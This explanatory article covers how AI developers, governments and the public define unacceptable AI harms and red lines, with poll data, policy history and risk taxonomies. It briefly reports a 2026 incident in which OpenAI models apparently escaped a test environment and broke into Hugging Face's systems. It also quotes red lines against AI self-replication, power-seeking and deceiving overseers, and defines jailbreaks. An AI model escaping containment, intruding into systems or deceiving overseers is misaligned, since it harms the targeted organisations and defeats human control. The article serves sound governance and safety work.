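# How AI companies identify and define unacceptable harms

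## What does it mean for an AI company to name unacceptable harms in advance?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) models that can write, program, draw and carry out tasks for almost anyone who asks. The same model may serve a hospital, a schoolchild and a fraudster, and no employee reviews every request. Before releasing a model, developers therefore name certain harms that they commit to preventing, even if that makes the product worse, and they base tests, filters and contract terms on those harms. Lawmakers have begun to name such harms too.

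Companies can name many unacceptable harms without controversy as long as the names stay general. Hardly anyone defends sexual images of children, the exposure of people's private lives or interference with elections. Disagreement tends to begin when someone has to decide whether a particular picture, dataset or message falls into one of these categories.

### Harm, hazard, risk and red line

An image generator that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude of them illustrates the difference between harm, hazard and risk. A *harm* is damage to people's lives, health, rights, property or institutions. Here, the person in the photograph could suffer humiliation, lost privacy and perhaps blackmail. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, in this case the model's ability to put a recognisable face on an invented nude body. A hazard can exist in a product for years without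 hurting anyone. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A generator that only a dozen vetted researchers can use contains the same hazard as one on a public website, but the risk is far smaller.

An *unacceptable harm* is one that a company or a legislature has resolved to prevent whatever the benefits of the product. A *red line* is a limit, stated in advance, on what an AI system may do or what people may use it for, and it is meant to apply without case-by-case weighing. For example, if a company treats undressing people in images without their consent as a red line, it makes no exception for a user who says the picture is only a joke. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), part of an international campaign run by two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed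 too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

### The steps of risk assessment

Risk managers in many industries follow five steps, which AI developers have largely adopted. They identify what could go wrong, for example that a user might upload a classmate's photograph. They analyse the risk by testing how often the generator complies, estimating how many people would try, and asking what happens to the victims. They decide how much of the risk is acceptable. They mitigate it, for instance by blocking uploads of real faces or scanning each picture before the user sees it. Finally, they monitor it, because users find new wordings and a new version of the model may behave differently. Some risk usually remains after the safeguards are in place, and the company has to compare this *residual risk* with the level it said it would accept.

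The team names unacceptable harms at two points in the sequence. It first lists possible harms, and it won't test for or filter a harm that nobody wrote down. It later decides what is acceptable, which turns an entry on the list into a limit. Measurement alone cannot settle that decision. If testers find that the generator undresses a real person in one of every 10,000 attempts, somebody still has to judge whether that rate is tolerable given the product's value to everyone else, and two careful people with the same test results can disagree.

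Sixteen companies accepted a version of these steps at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess the risks of their strongest models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold may be based on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where the company deploys the model, as long as someone can assess whether the model has crossed it.

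A Seoul threshold is less strict than a red line as the campaigners define it, which holds under any circumstances. Because the threshold includes the words "unless adequately mitigated," a developer may keep selling a dangerous model as long as its safeguards keep the residual risk below the threshold. The campaigners still count the companies' safety documents as early red lines, so in practice the term covers both strict and conditional limits.

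### What a line can be about

A company that has decided to ban undressing people in images still has to choose what its rule prohibits. It could prohibit an *outcome*, the creation of a nude image of a real person with its product and without that person's consent. Victims care about this outcome, but the company often learns of it late or never because such images circulate in private chats.

A rule about *use* is easier to write. A company can forbid customers to use the generator to undress people, and close the accounts of those who do, although the model can still make the picture. An essay on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, places the ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in this category because people may not create it even if a system can produce it.

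A rule about the model's *behaviour* requires the model to refuse, whoever asks and however they phrase the request. The essay calls for such rules to hold even against "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The developer therefore has to show before release that the refusals will survive deliberate attack.

Or the developer can draw the line at a *capability* and build a generator that cannot produce convincing nudity, for example by leaving nude images out of its training data. This also takes a tool away from art teachers and medical illustrators. For the most severe risks, companies usually require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, rather than ruling the capability out. The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's rule that, if a model's skill at cyberattacks passes a critical level, the company must "halt further development" until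 it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

The choice matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Users can then remove the refusals, and the developer can't stop them by closing their accounts. Governments and companies acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Leaving a capability out of the model is a more lasting safeguard after publication, at least until someone retrains the model.

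Advocates of red lines do not always separate capability from behaviour. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a group of scientists wrote that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval, and that none "should take actions to unduly increase its power". The first rule prohibits a capability, so a model that could copy itself would break it even if it never did, while the second prohibits only behaviour. The statement's rule on cyberattacks combines a capability with an outcome, since it covers only attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

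The wording of any line has to let someone decide real cases. A definition that two people, or an automated test, can use to do this is an *operational definition*. The essay on the OECD site proposes reaching one by marking what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For the image generator, a nude drawing of an invented adult might be definitely acceptable, and a fake naked photograph of a named classmate definitely unacceptable. The grey area includes a real person edited into a bikini, a satirical painting of a naked president, and an adult who uploads a self-portrait but cannot prove whose body it is. The essay suggests that some lines will probably be much harder to sharpen than others. "Self-replication" might suit a technical definition because it involves identifiable actions, whereas "power-seeking"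 raises the question of whether even a persuasive answer to a prompt would count.

### Where companies write their lines down

Two kinds of company document contain these limits. One is the *frontier safety framework*, which explains how a developer assesses and limits the most severe risks of its strongest models. Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Safety and research staff typically draft the framework, senior management approves it, and the company itself applies it when deciding whether to train, release or hold back a model. Most of the limits in a framework are *capability thresholds*, which are stated abilities, sometimes defined numerically, that trigger stronger safeguards.

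A *usage policy* governs what customers may do. Policy and legal staff generally write it with the teams that deal with abuse, and customers accept it along with the terms of service. The company enforces it every day through automated filters, human reviewers and account bans, mostly after the model is on sale.

The undressing generator falls almost entirely under the usage policy. One fake picture can wreck a person's life, but frontier frameworks concentrate on harms of a much larger scale, such as mass casualties or crippled infrastructure. Because the harms that most people object to are split between the two documents, someone who read only a company's framework could conclude that the company had no position on CSAM, and someone who read only the usage policy would not learn when the company would stop developing a model.

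### Reasons for and against deciding early

Commercial pressure is at its worst just before a launch. The developer has spent the money, a rival may have released something similar, and the people who must decide whether a flaw is tolerable are often the ones who would have to announce the delay. A worried employee can then cite a limit agreed a year earlier. The essay describes the same pressure between countries and warns of a "race to the bottom" without a common minimum. Large customers can also press a company to loosen its limits. According to the Global Call's organisers, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

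Some harm also cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a fake nude once strangers have copied it, or model weights once they are published. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards. The essay accepts that these may deal with some harms, but argues that they cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control over AI. They also fall short for smaller harms, because compensating the victim of a fake nude does not remove the picture from other people's phones.

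Setting limits in advance also makes a company predictable. An illustrator can find out before paying whether a tool will draw nudes, and outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did. Neither would be possible if the company made its rules only as complaints arrived.

One objection to naming harms in advance is that people cannot list harms they have not thought of. A team writing rules for an image generator that took only text prompts might ban requests for "nude celebrities" and never consider that a later version would edit uploaded photographs of private individuals. Supporters of red lines concede this. The IDAIS scientists called their list non-exhaustive, and the organisers of the Global Call endorse no specific line. At Seoul the companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. That is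 sensible, but a company that can rewrite a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient loses much of the limit's protection against pressure at launch. The objection seems to be a stronger argument against treating a list as complete than against having one, since a use may be missing only because nobody has considered it yet.

### How red lines entered the debate

The IDAIS statement came out of the second International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* counted 24 signatories, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Their five red lines covered self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any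 of these. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. The research organisation FAR.AI, whose project hosted the meeting, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that senior Chinese officials reacted enthusiastically.

Ten weeks later, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai took up the scientists' idea in the Seoul commitments. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the threshold. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

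The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, was an attempt to replace those separate thresholds with shared ones. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent figures, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working definitions and robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers planned for a more modest result, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to start work on a treaty. They also held workshops and took the idea to expert gatherings such as the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law.

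Governments have since discussed AI safety at length but set few red lines. On 7 September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked them to agree on some, as Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Two weeks later 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and proposed exploring an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they didn't name any thresholds. The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

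The Paris declaration of 9 November went further on procedure. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, mechanisms to shut them down and better reporting of incidents. The Dutch government's copy lists nine countries and nine companies. But the text contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration was too weak. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (by late 2027), according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

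With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the agreement that the Global Call requested does not appear to exist. Narrower understandings do exist. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Paris signatories concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and did not mention sexual images, privacy or elections. Companies and individual legislatures have written most of the limits now in effect on those harms, including the European Union's ban on sexual images made without consent.

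## Which harms do people of opposing political views agree are unacceptable?

Most of the evidence on whether left and right agree about AI harms comes from the United States, where pollsters routinely report Democrats' and Republicans' answers separately. Democrats and Republicans appear to agree firmly that sexual images of children, sexual images of adults who did not consent, and faked campaign advertisements are unacceptable. They largely agree about what is wrong in surveillance, but they split over whether the government may overrule a company that refuses to take part. Large majorities of both parties also reject hate speech, although pollsters seldom ask them what they mean by it.

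### What Democrats and Republicans both reject

For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov asked 1,082 adult US citizens in April 2026 whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do each of ten things, chosen at random for each person from a list of 15. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose "should not be allowed".

| What the AI tool would do | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
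|---|---|---|---|
| Generate sexually explicit content of children | 95 | 90 | 92 |
| Generate "undressed" images of children (underwear or bikinis, no nudity) | 92 | 91 | 88 |
| Generate sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 89 | 88 | 87 |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 91 | 81 | 86 |
| Identify private individuals in images without their consent | 82 | 72 | 78 |
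| Recommend how people should vote | 75 | 73 | 72 |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 88 | 70 | 73 |
| Generate "undressed" images of real adults (no nudity) | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 64 | 62 | 52 |

Only about 190 to 290 people from each group answered each item. By a rough calculation, a gap between the parties of less than seven to twelve points, depending on the item, could be due to chance. The differences between Democrats and Republicans in the first six rows are within that range, but the parties clearly differ on weapons. The last two rows are borderline.

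Opinions also sometimes differ more by gender or age than by party. A ban on "undressed" images of real adults was supported by 87% of women but only 65% of men, a wider gap than the one between the parties. Support for a ban on voting recommendations was almost the same across parties, but it was 62% among people under 45 and more than 80% among older people.

Other polls confirm the result on children. In YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*, 96% of respondents said companies should not be allowed to generate undressed images of children. YouGov ran the poll after people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to undress women and children in pictures. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin* reported a poll of 2,000 voting-age adults. In that poll, 93% of people who had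 voted for Kamala Harris and 96% of those who had voted for Donald Trump opposed chatbots holding sexual conversations with minors.

Agreement weakens when protecting children means restricting something lawful. Change Research (2026) found that 69% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans would support laws blocking online pornography for under-18s, but voters as a whole split 50% to 44% on blocking it for everyone. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) found that far more people favour than oppose that ban in both parties, but only 54% of Democrats and Democratic leaners support it, with 23% opposed. PRRI's *Americans’ Views on Pornography* reports that in 2025, 58% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans wanted pornography to stay legal in all or most cases. So nearly everyone supports a company that forbids sexual images of children,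 but a company deciding whether adults may generate erotica will offend a large group either way.

### Elections and surveillance

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults. They read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had checked. Afterwards, 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats favoured prohibiting deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio) in campaign advertisements, "such as to depict an opponent saying something they did not". This is stronger evidence of agreement than most polls provide, because respondents considered opposing arguments instead of giving a first reaction.

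The researchers repeated the question in February 2026 with 2,509 adults and found 85% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats in favor. That summer they asked it in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), the lowest support from either party in any of those places was 71%. These results are good evidence of agreement about campaign deepfakes. But the researchers chose the proposals for the series because earlier surveys had found majority support in both parties, so the results are poor evidence of how often Americans agree on AI in general.

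The question also described a clear case, a campaign using a fake in its own advertising. When YouGov asked about realistic images of public figures without mentioning deception or campaigns, 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed. Support also varied with the wording in Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*. There, 84% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats supported protection against deepfakes that use a person's voice or likeness without permission. Fewer respondents, 75%, supported a right to license one's likeness for AI training, and the researchers concluded that people prefer protection from harm to rights of ownership.

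The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, polled 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over mass domestic surveillance. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 74% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Of all respondents, 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products even if the government disagrees. However, 57% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply.

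Republicans answered differently when a poll question specified how the government would use its power. In a poll commissioned by Demand Progress, 52% of Republicans said the government should not be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access to AI for analysing citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against such surveillance, so it had an interest in that result. Its question also differed from ITIF's, so the two figures do not contradict each other. They suggest that a company refusing surveillance work can expect agreement that the surveillance is harmful, but much less agreement that it has the right to refuse.

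Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Privacy and child safety were the only two of eight areas in which a majority of respondents wanted more than a minimal government role. Only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, and 15% trusted AI companies, though these are the institutions most likely to set limits.

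### What lawmakers have voted for

A vote in a legislature is a harder test of agreement than a poll because legislators have to accept a whole text, including its definitions and penalties. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It met almost no opposition in Congress. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, which passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, meaning that no senator objected and no votes were counted. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

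Legislators agreed almost completely about the harm, and the remaining objections were about the procedure for removing the images. Both votes against the bill came from Republicans, one of whom, Thomas Massie, called it ripe for abuse. Civil liberties groups had a related worry, that platforms would delete lawful pictures to meet the 48-hour deadline rather than check each complaint. In March, Trump had told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online. He seems to have been joking, but critics feared something similar, that a politician would use a rule against sexual images to remove criticism.

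The Senate's other lopsided AI vote of 2025 is weaker evidence of agreement about harms. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. A senator could have done so to protect children, musicians or the powers of the states, and the tally doesn't show which. Outside the United States, the European Parliament has also voted to ban AI tools that undress people.

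### When the public ranks or writes the rules

Some companies and civic groups have let participants propose or rank the rules, whereas pollsters and legislators choose which harms to put to people. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,000 Americans to say what mattered most to them in keeping AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond. For the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants repeatedly chose which of two statements mattered more to them, and they could add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the final 136 statements, including all of the top five.

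Misuse, which included misinformation, hate speech and help with violence, ranked highest among the specific kinds of risk, but below oversight, public understanding and good governance. The organisers scored each statement by its ratio of wins to losses. They matched their sample to the census on age, gender, income and region, but did not list political party. The ranking therefore shows the priorities of the crowd as a whole, but not whether opposing camps shared them, because a statement that one camp loves and another dislikes may still win most of its contests.

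In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot using Polis, an online discussion tool. Polis groups people by how they vote, without asking their party. It then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. If 90% of each of two groups agree, the statement scores 0.81. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, it scores only 0.38, even though about two thirds of all participants support it when the groups are equal in size. This score is therefore more useful than an overall majority to a developer who wants rules that both groups will accept.

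In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared public preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers had chosen prompts on which reasonable people might differ, so the 80% figure does not measure agreement about flagrant harms. They also did not report results by political view.

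Participants' written reasons show that people who agree a request is harmful may still want quite different responses to it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 of these prompts, including criteria that contradict each other. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. On balance, participants did not want the model to help, even within the law. But they gave positive ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of compatible criteria for each prompt, and warned that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

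Experts have tried something similar. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed session at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, held that year in London. The organisers, who are also behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including officials and staff of AI companies, and asked which risks should never be permitted. The answers fell into seven domains:

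- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Within those domains, participants discussed lines against systems that can generate CSAM and against monitoring people for their political beliefs. The organisers wrote that the specific lines had notable support but "do not represent full consensus among participants", and they did not report how many participants supported each one. Participants argued over what should count as "material" manipulation, and some warned that broad bans meant to protect children could violate children's own freedom of expression. The session is weak evidence of agreement between political opponents because the organisers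 selected the participants and did not sort them by political view. It is more useful as a record of where even sympathetic experts disagreed, which was mostly over definitions.

### Where agreement ends

In YouGov's poll, 91% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans said AI tools should not generate hate speech against protected groups. Respondents supplied their own meanings for "hate speech" and "protected groups", and American politicians have openly fought over what both terms mean. The percentages alone therefore don't show that Democrats and Republicans agree about hate speech as they do about non-consensual sexual images.

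In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He instructed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and he called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a destructive ideology that threatens both qualities. His objections included the ideas of systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". One of his examples was a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

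Few people of any party would defend the absurd answer in that example, but everyday cases are harder. Suppose a user asks for a joke that deliberately calls a transgender colleague by the wrong pronoun. A developer who trains the model to refuse may believe this prevents harassment of a protected group. Someone who accepts the order's account of gender may see the refusal as the harm, because a company has built a contested belief into a tool that millions of people use. Both could have answered YouGov's question the same way. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants federal customers has a reason to take it into account in the models it offers to everyone.

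Misinformation divides people in much the same way. In Anthropic's survey, 52% of Americans were worried about AI and misinformation, the third most common of 20 fears. Yet the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Supporters of the change feared that officials would use the word "misinformation" to suppress opinions they disliked. That fear extends beyond the administration's supporters. FIRE, a free-speech group, found in its poll *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI in everyday life, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating it.

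People of opposing political views can agree more easily about a false polling date or a fake video of a candidate than about claims on vaccines or climate change, because someone can check the date or the video against a record. People who disagree about whom to believe on vaccines or climate change will also disagree about which statements are misinformation, and a company can't settle that disagreement by writing a stricter rule.

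### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

An idea from political philosophy helps explain why some of these agreements hold and others don't. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religions and moral beliefs could support the same basic principles of justice. He proposed an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group accepts the principles for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. He contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, so applying this distinction to rules for image generators stretches it, but it is still useful. A party that supports a ban on campaign deepfakes because it thinks deceiving voters is wrong will probably keep supporting the ban, while one that supports it because its opponents make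 better deepfakes may stop if that advantage disappears.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. People seem to agree in a similar way on banning non-consensual sexual images. A religious conservative may support the ban because the images are indecent, a feminist because they humiliate women, and a libertarian because the person shown did not consent. They can vote for the same bill without settling which reason is right.

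Sunstein also noticed the reverse, where people agree on an abstraction such as equality but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. "No hate speech" looks like an agreement of this second type, which commits people to less than the first. A company that confuses the two may think the public supports a specific rule when people agree only on the wording.

People who agree that something is unacceptable, but for different reasons, may disagree about a new case in which only some of those reasons apply. If an adult performer licenses her face for AI-made pornography, a libertarian who objected only to the lack of consent would no longer object, but a conservative who objected to the pornography itself still would. YouGov's figures may reflect this difference. Republican opposition falls from 87% for sexually explicit content of real adults to 68% for images that undress them only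 as far as underwear or a bikini, while Democratic opposition falls from 89% to 80%. Some Republicans may have objected mainly to the explicitness. But the first item included the words "without their consent" and the second did not, so some respondents may have assumed that the people in the second had consented.

### Who chooses the list

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) raise an objection that applies even to the harms everyone condemns. They argue that AI risks reflect "human choices about what to name, measure, and address", although companies and experts treat them as objective properties of a model. Institutions with their own incentives write the risk taxonomies, and the technical vocabulary gives these lists an authority that an openly political list would lack. One of their examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke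 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Press reports described a rogue agent. The independent investigators recorded several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident, but they treated governance as outside their remit.

The exercises above give the objection some support. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project's moderators removed statements they could not act on, such as the view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This was a reasonable way to produce usable advice for OpenAI, but people who rejected AI altogether could not register their view in the ranking. The White House's wish to remove misinformation from a risk framework is a more obvious case, though including it was also a choice.

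One answer is that companies can use a list governments agreed on long ago. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) argues that international human rights treaties and declarations already provide a tested taxonomy, which courts and UN bodies have interpreted for decades. It includes privacy, health, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The paper also recommends the UN's guidance for businesses, under which a company judges the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. A fake nude of one schoolgirl affects few people but is grave and nearly impossible to undo, so this method gives a company grounds to treat it as severe, whereas frontier safety frameworks, which emphasize mass casualties, do not.

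Four of the five authors are listed at Google, one of them for work done before leaving, and Domino and Weedon warn about this sort of corporate influence. But a company that adopts human rights as its list gives up some control over it, and Domino and Weedon also favour a human rights approach. The larger difficulty is that rights on the list conflict. For example, a company deciding whether to remove a satirical nude of a president has to weigh privacy against free expression.

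Governments have not accepted the whole list either. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but because of its own free speech protections, it entered a reservation to the article that requires states to prohibit incitement to racial or religious hatred. It has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, though in 2002 it ratified that convention's optional protocol against the sale and sexual exploitation of children.

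## How do companies find harms before they happen?

A company can start with a list of harms others have compiled, or look for harms that aren't on any list. A published list is quick to use and covers subjects the team knows little about. Searching for new harms takes longer, and the results depend heavily on who takes part. Risk managers use both approaches, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They record the results in a risk register, ideally with the assumptions behind each entry.

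### How people build lists of harms

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could borrow. One is the *risk taxonomy*, an organized list of the kinds of harm or risk that AI may bring. To make one, a team usually lists every risk it already knows about, sorts the risks into categories and looks for gaps. Ideally, each risk fits only one category and the categories together cover everything.

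Sorting known scenarios can be enough to reveal gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind drew a grid of AI accidents that could end in catastrophe, with technical causes along one side and routes to disaster along the other. When they placed published scenarios in the grid, they found none for two of the combinations.

Many current lists descend from one that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, describe its six groups, which contain 21 narrower categories:

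- representation and toxicity
- misinformation
- information and safety
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity
- socioeconomic and environmental harms

Weidinger and colleagues later also sorted harms by where they arise. The harm from a fake voice, for instance, might arise from the model's ability to imitate a speaker, from a listener believing the imitation, or from a wider loss of trust in telephone calls.

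The DeepMind list had no category for a product that doesn't work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added one, for system failures and limitations, when they adapted the list. The extra category made a large difference when Rao and colleagues sorted the same set of developer-reported risks under both versions. More than 62% of the risks fell under representation and toxicity in the DeepMind version, compared with 44% in the nearest equivalent category of the MIT version.

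The MIT researchers used their adapted list to organise the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from other people's lists. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 sources, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The current version has 1,725 entries from 74 sources, as *The AI risk repository* (2026) reports. The researchers sort each entry into one of seven domains and one of 24 subdomains. They also sort entries by whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it is caused before or after release.

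Some harms appear in several sources and are counted each time, so the database's total of 1,725 overstates the number of distinct harms. But pooling the sources helps find risks that a single list would miss. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough list omitted about 30% of the risks found across all of them.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard tests for AI products, made a much shorter list for a different purpose, testing the safety of chatbots. Its test, *AILuminate*, has 12 hazard categories. Three cover violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes. Eight cover the sexual exploitation of children, weapons that kill indiscriminately, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy violations and intellectual property violations. The last covers specialised advice, including advice on elections.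 The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and researchers, points out that most of the 12 involve activities that are illegal in most countries.

Unlike most taxonomies, MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the kinds of user who might send a hazardous request and gives guidelines for deciding whether an answer is "violating" or "non-violating". Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts, and separate AI models grade the answers by those guidelines. For each language, MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. The standard comes closer to an operational definition of harm than any of the longer lists, but it covers only harms that appear in a chatbot's answers.

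### What companies and governments had in common

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), Yi Zeng and colleagues built a taxonomy of AI risks from rules already in use. They used eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They read every line themselves instead of using language models, to avoid invented entries. They made each specific prohibition a detailed category, then grouped the resulting 314 categories into 45 broader ones, those into 16, and those into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

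The list has 314 categories partly because the researchers combined each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories. They treated discrimination similarly, which produced 60 more. Together, these two groups make up 42% of the list.

To compare companies, Zeng and colleagues grouped the 16 documents into 13 sets. Some developers have more than one set because the researchers counted old and new policies, or rules for a platform and for a downloadable model, separately. For four of the 45 broader categories, the table shows how many sets specified the category and whether the paper names it among those shared by all three governments.

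| Category | Company policy sets, out of 13 | Shared by the EU, US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 | No |
| Unauthorised privacy violations | 13 | Yes |
| Deterring democratic participation | 1 | No |
| Non-consensual nudity | 1 | No |

Among the companies' policies, only Baidu's had no rule on child sexual abuse. The researchers read the three governments' policies on AI and data, where general criminal law probably made such a rule seem unnecessary, so the "No" for governments in that row does not mean that any of them tolerates such material. The American document they used, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, did cover harm to children.

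Only OpenAI's 2024 usage policies had a rule in the category on democratic participation, which includes discouraging people from voting and misstating who may vote. Other developers may still have addressed elections, because the taxonomy has separate categories for other political uses.

The figure for non-consensual nudity is more surprising, because Americans of both parties firmly reject it. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specified it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers of text-only models had less reason to mention it.

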